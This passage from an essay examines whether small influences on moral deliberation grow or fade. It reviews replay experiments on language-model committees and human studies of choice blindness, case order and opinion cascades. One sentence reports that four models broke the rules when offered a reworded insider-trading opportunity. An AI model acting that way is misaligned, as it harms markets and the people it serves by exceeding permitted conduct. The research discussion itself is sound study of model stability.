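Asking the person about her views every day for sixty years would give more than 20,000 entries. These would help with quantities that fluctuate daily, such as how strongly she feels about a case, but not much with major revisions, because thousands of identical answers between two conversions contain little information about what produces conversions. Pooling many people's records supplies more revisions but requires assuming that they all follow the same rule. Even then, two people with the same recorded position may differ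 in unrecorded ways.

Better methods can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) estimated many of the exponents of a simulated twenty-variable system from about 100,000 points, and calculated that older methods would need at least 10¹⁴. But even 100,000 is far more entries than any record of moral revisions has.

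### The search for chaos in economic data

Economists have looked for chaos in human affairs using single histories, with better data than moral historians are likely to get. In the 1980s, several wondered whether booms and recessions might come from a deterministic rule inside the economy instead of from outside shocks. William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised a test that compares short stretches of a record. Suppose two randomly chosen entries are close 30% of the time. If the entries are independent, two stretches of three entries should be close at all three places 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. A clearly higher figure indicates that the entries depend on one another. The same calculation can be done with categories by counting two entries as close only when they are identical.

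Since ordinary autocorrelation also raises this figure, economists usually fitted a linear model first and tested what it left unexplained. Brock and Chera Sayers applied such methods to American business-cycle data in 1988 and found considerable evidence of nonlinearity but only weak evidence of chaos. According to Theiler and colleagues, Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron tested stock returns against shuffled versions of the same returns. A significant difference in such a test shows that the order of the returns matters, but it could come from chaos or from the clustering of calm and turbulent periods.

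According to a later assessment, *The prediction of future from the past*, many researchers in the 1980s overlooked the limits of short records, and misleading papers appeared even in important journals. *Chaotic time series Part I*, a review of methods, concludes that fields which rely on annual data, including economics, need methods that work with less data before anyone can establish chaos with certainty. Matilla-García and Ruiz Marín were still proposing new tests for financial returns more than twenty years after Brock and his colleagues began.

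Economies could still be chaotic despite the economists' results, since a chaotic system with many variables would be very hard to distinguish from noise in records of that length. The results suggest that chaos would be at least as hard to detect in moral histories, which are shorter and usually lack a numerical scale.

### Claims that one history can support

A few entries in a record can be enough to refute some claims about how a person's views change. Suppose a woman is vegetarian at both 20 and 21, and vegetarian at 30 but eating meat at 31. These four entries show that her diet in one year does not by itself determine her diet in the next, although something else about her or her surroundings may still have determined both outcomes.

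With a few dozen entries, a biographer could reasonably claim that someone's earlier positions affected her later ones, or that she moved from one position to another more often than she would have if her choices were independent. Fifty annual surveys of a society's views on capital punishment might show how quickly departures from a trend fade and whether large changes cluster in time. But fifty entries are enough to estimate a Lyapunov exponent only for a system with at most 1.7 dimensions, and it is hard to believe that fewer than two variables govern those views.

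A claim of sensitive dependence is harder to support because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. When a biographer writes that her subject became a pacifist because he happened to pick up a certain novel, she is comparing his life with one in which he never read it. His diary describes only the life he lived, so it may contain good evidence that the novel moved him, but it cannot rule out that he would have become a pacifist anyway, perhaps after reading a different book a year later. A near-return could provide the missing comparison if he had been in almost the same state twice and read the novel only once. This is unlikely because people remember what has happened to them, so better evidence would come from running the same deliberation again with one small change.

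## What happens when deliberation is replayed with a small change?

Language models now discuss policy questions and judge moral cases, and researchers have begun to replay these deliberations, first from exactly the same start and then from slightly altered starts. By comparing the replays, researchers can distinguish explanations that they could not tell apart from a single record. People's deliberations cannot be rerun this way, so the closest substitute is to put similar groups through the same process in parallel.

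### What each explanation predicts

Researchers first need to replay the deliberation unchanged to see whether the verdict varies anyway. Suppose a model condemns a lie, then excuses it after someone moves a comma. If the model sometimes excuses the lie without that change, the new verdict doesn't show that the comma mattered.

| Explanation | Exactly the same start | Slightly different starts | As the starting gap shrinks |
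|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Runs diverge | Runs diverge | Runs still diverge |
| Ignorance alone | Runs agree | Runs stay close | Forecasts improve in step with measurement |
| Sensitive dependence | Runs agree | Runs separate | The time to separate grows with the logarithm of 1/gap |
| A boundary between attractors | Runs agree | Most changes do nothing and a few switch the endpoint | Fewer and fewer changes switch the endpoint |

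The row for ignorance describes a process that is hard to forecast only because the observer knows too little about where it started. If each step halves a number, measuring the starting number twice as precisely makes every forecast twice as precise.

The logarithm in the row for sensitive dependence comes from exponential growth. If a small gap δ grows by a factor of e^λ at each step, the number of steps it needs to reach a noticeable size Δ is

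n = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The next table applies this to the doubling map and compares it with two familiar systems that are not chaotic. One is the pair of clocks, whose hands move further apart at every step by an amount equal to the starting gap. The other is the cube-root rule, which has its boundary at zero.

| Starting gap | Doubling map: steps to a gap of 0.25 | Clocks: steps to a gap of 0.25 | Cube-root rule: share of starts where the change switches the endpoint |
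|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | 12 | 2,500 | 0.005% |
| 0.000001 | 18 | 250,000 | 0.00005% |

An experiment with only one size of change gives only one row of this table, which isn't enough to distinguish the doubling map from the clocks, because nobody knows in advance how fast the gap should grow. A second size makes the difference visible. If the gap is a hundred times smaller, the doubling map needs six or seven more steps, while the clocks need a hundred times as many. The changes also have to start small because the scale is bounded. A gap that starts at a tenth of its maximum can double only three times, and almost any growing curve would fit so short a stretch.

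This is a problem for experiments that alter a text. The smallest possible edit is one character, and there is no agreed way to measure how much smaller a change it is to move a comma than to replace a word. Inside a language model, however, the text becomes long lists of numbers, which a researcher can change by any amount the machine's numerical precision allows.

### Why reruns of a language model can differ

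A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next. Under greedy decoding, which users usually request by setting the "temperature" to zero, it always writes the token with the highest score, so in principle the process is deterministic.

In practice, the same request can still produce different answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. On a server, that order depends partly on which other requests it is handling at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can determine which one is chosen. Each step is deterministic, but users of an online service don't control other customers' requests, so the variation looks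 random to them.

### Twenty wordings of the same case

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, removed this noise by running everything on one graphics chip with fixed settings. They set up committees of five agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Each committee discussed a policy case for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 cases covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

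Exact reruns gave identical results. The researchers then gave the committee each case in 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI system, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. In nearly every case, the committee's average preferences for the different versions moved apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed.

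This is good evidence that noise was not responsible. There is also some evidence that discussion magnified the differences. When the agents gave a single independent judgment without discussion, changes in wording often altered the decision less, especially in the cases where the committees had been least stable.

It is weaker evidence of sensitive dependence. A rephrased paragraph is not a tiny change, and the experiment did not try progressively smaller changes to test the logarithmic law. More importantly, every agent received the text of the case again in every round, so the altered wording was a lasting influence, more like a difference in two systems' rules than in their starting states. Two people who reread slightly different accounts of the same event every morning may drift apart because of the repetition, even if the effect of a single reading would fade. The researchers could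 separate these possibilities by using the altered wording only in the first round and the original wording afterwards.

The committees chose between policies, and no agent was asked to examine its principles or make its judgments consistent, so the experiment did not measure moral reflection. It does show that one small model's discussions can be unstable, which is some reason to suspect the same of moral discussions between such models.

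### How much the slopes show

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through companies' online services, where exact reruns were not identical, so these results need separate treatment. All these runs used the same wording at temperature zero, so the differences between them began as noise. At each round, the researchers averaged the distance between the preferences of every pair of runs. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that average from round 3 to round 20. They describe the slope as an index of instability similar to a Lyapunov exponent, not as proof of chaos.

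The table gives their four slopes for a case about health policy. The last two rows are calculations for imaginary runs whose distance follows a simple formula from round 0.

| Committee or formula | Slope per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
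| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Distance grows with the square root of the round number | 0.051 | 2.6 times |
| Distance grows by the same amount each round | 0.102 | 6.7 times |

Even the largest slope is only fivefold growth over 17 rounds, on a scale with a fixed maximum. Under a doubling map, a small difference would grow that much in less than three steps.

A positive slope does not require exponential growth either, since the logarithm of any growing distance rises. The square-root formula describes committees that move randomly and independently of each other, and its slope is close to two of the four measured slopes. A steady drift gives a larger slope than any of the four. The online results are therefore what one might expect if noise only accumulated, though they don't rule out that the discussion magnified it.

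In another experiment, the researchers let each agent see only the last three arguments instead of the usual 15, and the slope fell in all four cases they tried. They conclude that agents carry differences forward by reusing earlier arguments, which seems plausible. But a shorter memory would also stop old noise from accumulating, so the lower slope does not show that small differences were growing exponentially.

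### Nudging the numbers inside the model

In a later study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the same researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), altered the model's internal state instead of its text. They again used committees of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time discussing how to pay for universal health coverage. They looked at the margin, the difference between the scores of the two leading tokens. At selected tokens, they nudged the internal state once, late in the model's computation, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. They call such a change a branch. Without a nudge, all 1,280 replays reproduced the original tokens exactly.

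The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials where the margin was small and in none of the 2,560 trials where it was large. Nudges chosen to reduce the margin produced a branch 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for nudges chosen to increase it.

Subtracting the totals reported without the largest nudges from those reported with them shows how the low-margin results depend on nudge size. A nudge of size 1 is as large as the internal state.

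| Size of nudge | Low-margin trials | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 3,200 | 142 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 640 | 128 (20%) |
| 1 | 640 | 334 (52%) |

This looks like the boundary pattern. Most small nudges have no effect, a few change a close choice, and that share falls as the nudges get smaller. However, a window of ten tokens is too short to rule out sensitive dependence, because a smaller nudge might take longer to have an effect.

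A changed token may also leave the decision unchanged. The researchers ran 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in only three. These 15 were selected because they had already branched, so three in 15 is not the chance that a small nudge changes a decision. The three cases do show that a nudge can change the final decision, since the unaltered replays reproduced everything exactly.

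Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked the gap between runs for longer. They slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, and measured the distance between its internal states in the altered and unaltered runs. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance could shrink during this period. It jumped when the runs first produced different tokens.

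They regard this as a signature of chaos, and in one respect it is, since a tiny change can eventually produce a very different text. But an exponential curve fitted the distances poorly, so they instead measured the number of tokens before the first difference, which is the right quantity for testing the logarithmic law. The usable changes ranged only from 0.00025 to 0.0005, because smaller ones were lost in rounding errors and larger ones altered the first token. If gaps double at every step, halving the starting gap delays separation by only one step, so a range this narrow cannot show which law holds.

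The shrink-then-jump pattern suggests a different law. If the gap stays roughly constant until it changes a close choice, and close choices occur at random, then halving the gap halves the chance of a change at each token and doubles the expected wait. The time to separate would grow in proportion to 1/gap, as it does for the clocks, and much faster than logarithmically. If the gap keeps shrinking, some pairs may never separate. Jaca and colleagues observed this when they limited how far back the model could look. With windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt dropped out of view before it had changed any choice, and the runs stayed identical from then on.

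Rounding errors provide a rough test over a much wider range. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They compared number formats, including the commonly used BF16 and FP32, whose rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of answer length across set-ups averaged about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a second set of mathematics problems, the averages were about 2,800 and 140 tokens.

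If a gap grew by even 1% per token, starting 65,000 times smaller would delay the separation by only about 1,100 tokens. Reasoning models often write far more than that, so exponential growth at this rate would still have pushed many of the FP32 runs apart. The results fit better with a rounding error that stays small unless it meets a near tie, which happens less often when the error is smaller. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Recomputing the final scores more precisely only when the margin was below a threshold raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. The benefit vanished with larger batches, where more of the error came from earlier in the computation.

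A language model may therefore be unstable only at close choices. A Lyapunov exponent describes this badly, because small differences are not stretched smoothly as they are in the doubling map. The instability could still make a long text practically impossible to predict if close choices are common and some of them matter.

### Verdicts on moral cases

The experiments closest to ethics ask a model for a single judgment, with no further reflection. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame in the original stories and in altered versions. Because the temperature was above zero, the models' answers could vary by chance, and the researchers measured this variation by running each original story three times.

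Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Most of this apparent effect may be noise, because the models' verdicts also differed 4% to 13% of the time when the unaltered text was rerun. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range, but a change of narrator is a large edit and may suggest different things about the people involved.

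Altered verdicts were most common in ambiguous cases, particularly those in which the model had blamed nobody. A model was also more likely to change its verdict after a story was edited if its verdicts on the original were inconsistent. A boundary between verdicts, combined with noise, would produce this pattern, because either an edit or a chance event can change a verdict near the boundary.

Some verdicts seem to lie far from any boundary. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which studied how models respond to an opportunity for insider trading, found that rewording the scenario severely affected four models. Three others, including GPT-5, never broke the rules in 27,000 reworded trials. These three may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this particular scenario, which other researchers had already published. The trials cannot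 distinguish these explanations because every version kept the scenario's basic structure.

Other experiments show that order matters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 tended to adopt Claude's verdict when it spoke second, but hardly ever revised its own when both models answered simultaneously. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) give a cruder example in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered five questions about vaccines and hurting people quite differently when they came in reverse order.

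This is path dependence, and reversing the order of speakers is not a small change. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once. Their averages are probably reliable, but nobody can tell whether repeating a particular debate with the speakers in the same order would produce the same verdict.

A researcher could test moral reflection itself by asking a model to look for conflicts between its principles and its judgments, and to revise its answers to a fixed list of moral questions over many rounds. She would confirm that exact reruns give the same answers, then nudge the model's internal state in the first round only, and repeat this with nudges of many sizes. Counting the changed answers after each round would show whether a difference spreads through the model's moral views or stays in the answers it first affected, but none of the experiments described here did this.

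### Conversations that settle down

Other recent experiments found that model conversations tend to end up in predictable places. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two copies of the same model debated a controversial topic for 20 turns, and the researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers so that similar replies had similar lists. Debates by different models began in the same region of the space of these lists but gradually moved into separate regions, one for each model. When a model's debates were repeated with different random choices, they ended in much the same region, and so did discussions in which neither copy had to take a side. In those discussions, the copies' stated support for the topic also levelled off, at a different value for each model.

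Ko and Geiping also describe a pattern that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

These findings count against the idea that noise or small differences can send a conversation anywhere. But the regions are broad, and they partly reflect style, such as one model's tendency to comment on the conversation itself. Two debates can end in the same region while favouring different policies, just as two trajectories on Lorenz's attractor can be on different wings. Ko and Geiping's results are therefore compatible with committees reaching different decisions when someone rewords the case.

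Repeated self-correction can also settle down. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), a model extracted facts from medical notes and then repeatedly reviewed its own answers. After ten rounds, it had stopped changing its answers in 193 cases, while in the other 24 it kept switching between the same few values. One would expect fixed points and short cycles from a deterministic rule with finitely many states. However, questions about a medical note usually have a correct answer, which may make settling easier than in ethics.

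Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose a rule that would explain why opinions settle. Three agents discussed a medical diagnosis for five rounds, each seeing one neighbour's previous answer. In the proposed rule, each agent has a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling it back. If x is the agent's opinion, y its neighbour's and b its anchor, then

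next x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x).

Suppose we replay such a group with every opinion shifted by the same small amount. The anchors are unchanged and the neighbours' opinions have shifted equally, so the gap between each opinion and its original counterpart is multiplied by 1 − β every round. Pokharel and Dantu estimated an average β of about 0.35 for each of their three models. A gap would therefore shrink by about a third each round, to an eighth of its original size or less after five rounds. The fitting procedure allowed negative values of β, which would make gaps grow, but the average β in a run was zero or negative in at most 7% of runs for any model.

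This would be strong evidence of stability if the rule were clearly right, but it probably isn't right for every model. Estimates from some runs predicted other runs reasonably well for Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen3-32B, the estimates predicted no better on average than simpler rules without a hidden anchor, and for gpt-oss-20b they predicted much worse. The simpler rules, in which agents average their opinions or are drawn back to their own first answers, do not make gaps grow either. However, all these rules are smooth, so they would miss the sudden jumps that occur when a nudge tips a close choice between tokens. A few such choices could send a discussion somewhere else even if discussions are pulled towards an anchor on average.

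## Do small influences on people's moral views grow or fade?

Because nobody can rerun a person's deliberation, researchers compare people with one another or with their own earlier answers. They have secretly altered people's answers, changed the order of moral cases, and let separate groups form opinions on the same new issues. Many of these experiments found that seemingly trivial influences affect people's views, but few followed an influence long enough to show whether it grew.

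### Lasting and growing

Suppose a leaflet lowers a woman's approval of factory farming from 50 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and without it she would have stayed at 50. If she is still at 40 ten years later, the leaflet has had a lasting effect, but the gap between her actual view and the view she would have had is still 10 points, so its growth rate is zero.

Amplification requires the gap to widen, or to spread so that her new view of farming also changes her views on hunting, zoos and medical research. Sensitive dependence also requires that some influences far weaker than the leaflet eventually produce a large gap.

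The consequences of a lasting change can accumulate while the change stays the same size. Over ten years, the woman's different meals affect a great many animals, but her outlook is no further from her old one than it was on the day she read the leaflet.

Psychologists often report that an effect was still statistically significant after a week, which shows that it had not disappeared. To find out whether it had grown, they need to measure it at least twice after the influence.

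### How much answers change anyway

People change some of their answers even when no experimenter has tried to influence them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas (cases where someone can save several people by harming one) three times, six to eight days apart. Some participants changed their judgments from one week to another. Answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to other moral questions, which suggests that the changes were not just due to the dilemmas being difficult by design. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability for the items on two general questionnaires about morality.

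These studies introduced no influence, so they cannot show one growing or fading. Their results may also reflect measurement error, since someone with a steady opinion may mark a scale slightly differently each time. With three rounds of questions, researchers can check for this, because measurement error alone would make the first and third answers differ about as much as the first and second, while a real drift in people's views would make them differ more.

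### Answers that someone else altered

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether she accepts it as her own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements about moral principles or current moral issues on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then came off the questionnaire, leaving reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that it should.

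Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. This shows that people can defend a position they did not choose, but not whether the new position lasts, because the researchers explained the trick immediately and did not retest anyone. The influence was also large, since an accepted reversal moved the average answer by 4.4 points.

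*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) added follow-up tests. Participants at a Swedish university rated political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The software moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second repeated it with 232. In both, people accepted about half of the alterations.

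The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

| Answers | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted alterations, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Accepted alterations, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Unaltered answers, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

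The influence faded, though a good deal of it remained after a week. The figures for accepted alterations probably exaggerate its size, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they were less confident about, and such answers may change more easily anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, with all the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, the average shift towards the false answer in the first experiment was 12.8 points after a few minutes and 4.6 after a week. In the second, it was 12.1 and 7.3. The alteration itself had moved a typical answer by about 50 points, so the effect shrank at each stage.

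Explaining the false answer increased its influence. Across both experiments, people who accepted the false answer and explained it shifted by about 30 points at first and 20 a week later, compared with about 20 and 10 for those who only confirmed it. Both groups moved back by about 10 points during the week. If reasoning had amplified the change, the shift in the group that gave reasons should have grown after the first session.

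A lasting shift might also come from misremembering rather than a change of view. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted an alteration later misremembered their original answer 70% of the time, compared with 19% for unaltered answers. Someone who tries to be consistent with what she thinks she said will repeat the false answer whether or not it has persuaded her.

Alternatively, participants may notice the alteration and go along with it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tracked the pupils of people who had chosen between two pictures and then saw the one they had rejected. Pupils widened even when people did not report the swap, and some admitted afterwards that they had noticed it. This casts doubt on the idea that people are blind to their own choices. But the experiments involved 64 people choosing between pictures, and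 people may behave differently on moral questions.

Other results are mixed. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that swapping people's choices between faces briefly changed their preferences, but according to Strandberg and colleagues the effect was gone after a week. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) shifted people's religious attitudes by more than one standard deviation. This large shift is not evidence of growth, because reversing someone's answer about life after death is already a large influence.

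### What an average can hide

A fading average effect is weaker evidence against chaos than it seems, because large effects on individuals can cancel out. Suppose that people's views are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1 and all follow the doubling map, and a researcher raises every view by 0.0001. After 12 steps, 59% of people are 0.41 higher than they would otherwise have been, and the other 41% are 0.59 lower. The average effect is zero, even though the influence has changed everyone's view by a large amount. If the researcher measured only the average upward shift, they would wrongly conclude that the influence had vanished.

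The unaltered answers are better evidence of stability. Every participant's week contained small disturbances, such as news stories, arguments with friends and poor sleep. If their effects had quickly grown to the width of the scale, the unaltered answers would have scattered across it. Instead, at least 83% were still on their original side of the midpoint after a week.

This makes rapid amplification unlikely for most people's views on these issues but does not rule out growth over many years. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party affiliations were stable. Only a minority of their individual attitudes fluctuated, and those changed gradually. But a person's friends and family may help keep her affiliation stable, so its stability does not show that her reflection would be stable without them.

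### The order of moral cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people see moral cases affects their judgments about those cases and, later, the principles they accept. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups. One pair of cases was the trolley pair from Freivogel's example, diverting the trolley and pushing a man in front of it. Many philosophers explain the difference between the two by the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

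Among philosophers who saw the diversion case first, 54% rated the two cases as equivalent, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine. Those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to rate the cases as equivalent and less likely to endorse the doctrine. The order effects were similar in size in all three groups.

Here an influence did spread, from judgments about cases to a general principle. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a small difference spreading from one moral judgment to others. If the principle then changed a philosopher's views about war or euthanasia, and those views changed others, the initial influence would have grown. But the experiment measured only the first step, within a single session. Its result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people choose whichever principle fits the answers they have just given and might choose another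 one next month.

The percentages also don't show how many people the order affected. If 50% of one group and 60% of another accept a principle, the order may have led 10% of people to accept it, or it may have led 30% to accept it and 20% to reject it. For this kind of reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects by comparing different people. They tested the same people under different wordings instead.

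In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording, which is evidence that these influences persist through a short period of reflection. However, a delay within one session provides little evidence about years of moral thinking, and reflection may fail to remove an influence without enlarging it.

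The effects may also be quite regular. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes only judgments of acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when such an act comes directly after one they find unacceptable. If this is right, moral judgments are path dependent, but an observer who knows the order can predict which way they will move.

### Groups that took opposite sides

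In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) came closest to replaying the history of a whole society. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two online experiments. In each experiment, they randomly divided participants into ten "worlds" and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party's earlier participants had been more likely to agree with each statement.

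On 13 of the 20 issues in the first experiment, the party that was more likely to agree with a statement in one world was more likely to disagree with it in another. The gap between the parties was more than twice as large in the worlds with social influence than in those without it. The views of the first ten people to respond to an issue correlated at 0.67 with the pattern among everyone who responded later. In the second experiment, which participants played as a prediction game, social influence was weaker and this correlation was 0.42.

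Accidental differences among a few early participants therefore seem to have influenced hundreds of later ones. This is growth in the sense that the influence spread to more people. But each person answered each question only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the influence on any individual grew or faded.

The divergence doesn't prove sensitive dependence either, because the worlds differed by more than a small alteration. They contained different people, who arrived in a different order and made different chance decisions. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first experiment with a model in which chance affects every choice. They point out that identical initial conditions can lead to very different outcomes in this model.

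In a simple model, chance would produce most of the divergence between two groups even if their first members gave the same answer. Suppose people in each group choose one after another between two equally appealing answers. Each person has a 60% chance of choosing whichever answer is ahead, or an equal chance of choosing either if they are tied. The first person's answer is ahead in the long run two times out of three. Two separate groups end with opposite majorities 56% of the time when their first members disagree and 44% of the time when they agree.

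If we changed the first answer and kept all later chance events the same, the final majority would change one time in three. Whenever it did, the number of people whose answers differed between the two versions would grow by about one for every five new arrivals. This growth is steady, as with the two clocks, rather than exponential. The process also becomes less sensitive over time. Once an answer leads by ten, the other has less than a 1% chance of overtaking it for good.

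Other groups have reversed an early lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment, mostly on matters of taste, in which the researchers gave the less appealing of two options a false lead of about 110 to 10. After 3,500 people had responded, that option was behind on all seven questions. In the data from Macy and colleagues, by contrast, on 19 of the 20 issues the party less inclined to support a statement became its main supporter in at least one world.

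People may become more likely to choose an option when it moves from just behind to just ahead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues propose that if this increase is larger than the difference in the options' own appeal, the less appealing option can keep its lead indefinitely. In three sets of experiments, the less appealing option finished ahead at least once on 28 of the 29 questions that met this condition, and on only 5 of the 26 that did not.

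The design of the first experiment made such outcomes more likely. Macy and colleagues showed participants which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one percentage point had the same influence as a lead of forty. They did this because exact figures would have weakened the signal whenever someone went against the trend. They also chose issues on which people had few existing opinions, and they accept that strong religious or ideological commitments shape views on matters such as reproductive rights. Their results are good evidence that accidents can decide which side a party takes on a new issue, but much weaker evidence about convictions that people already hold.

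### A study that could detect growth

A better experiment would use honest influences of several sizes. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to read one, two, four or eight short arguments about eating meat. A control group would read morally neutral texts of the same length. Everyone would answer the same 30 moral questions beforehand, immediately afterwards, and after a day, a week, a month and six months. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys of this kind typically question each participant only once.

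At each stage, the researchers would count how many of a person's answers differed from her original ones, regardless of direction, so that opposite changes would not cancel out. The control group's average would measure ordinary fluctuation, and the amount by which the other groups' averages exceeded it would measure the effect of the influence.

If the influence fades, the excess will shrink towards zero. If it merely persists, the excess will stay about the same, and most of it will probably concern meat. If it grows, the excess will increase and spread to other topics. If differences grow exponentially, doubling every month, people who read four arguments should reach any given level of change about a month later than those who read eight, provided the initial effect is proportional to the number of arguments.

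The control group would eventually catch up, because ordinary life disturbs its members too and those disturbances would also grow. The excess would therefore rise and then fall. Researchers who measured it only at the end might wrongly conclude that the influence had faded, so the intermediate measurements matter.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 15% of the control group change their answer to a question, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 18%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they need about 2,400 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 16% would take about 20,000 in each group. Answering the same questions repeatedly might make people stick to their answers, so the researchers should question some participants only at the beginning and the end.

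The equivalent study for groups would run many parallel worlds and set the early answers artificially. Some worlds would start with a tie and others with one side ahead by 1, 2, 5 or 20. Comparing several worlds with identical early answers would show how much the outcome varies by chance. The study could then estimate how large an early lead has to be before it usually decides the outcome.

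## What would follow for idealized values if reflection were sensitive?

If studies like these found that small influences on people's moral views grow, the finding would matter most to those who think that what someone should value depends on what she would value after ideal reflection. On their view, things are valuable for her because her idealized self would value them, so reflection has no independent truth to discover. They would want to know whether anyone could find out where her reflection leads and whether she should defer to the result.

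### What better measurement buys

How far an observer can forecast someone's reflection depends on why it is hard to forecast. If the only obstacle is ignorance, the observer can improve the forecast by learning more. When gaps between trajectories neither grow nor shrink, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely makes every forecast a thousand times more precise. An observer who doesn't know the update rule also has to study the rule, by seeing how the person responds to arguments.

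Better measurement cannot remove the forecast error caused by chance events. Suppose these events move the weight someone gives to animal suffering up or down by about 0.01 a month. After 100 months, their typical combined effect is 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. If the initial measurement of the weight also had a typical error of 0.1, the forecast will typically be wrong by about 0.14. Even a perfect initial measurement would only reduce this to 0.1.

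With exponential sensitivity, better measurement always helps, but only slowly. The formula for how long two replays take to separate also gives the prediction horizon, the number of steps for which a forecast stays useful. Here δ is the observer's initial error, Δ is the largest error the observer can tolerate, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

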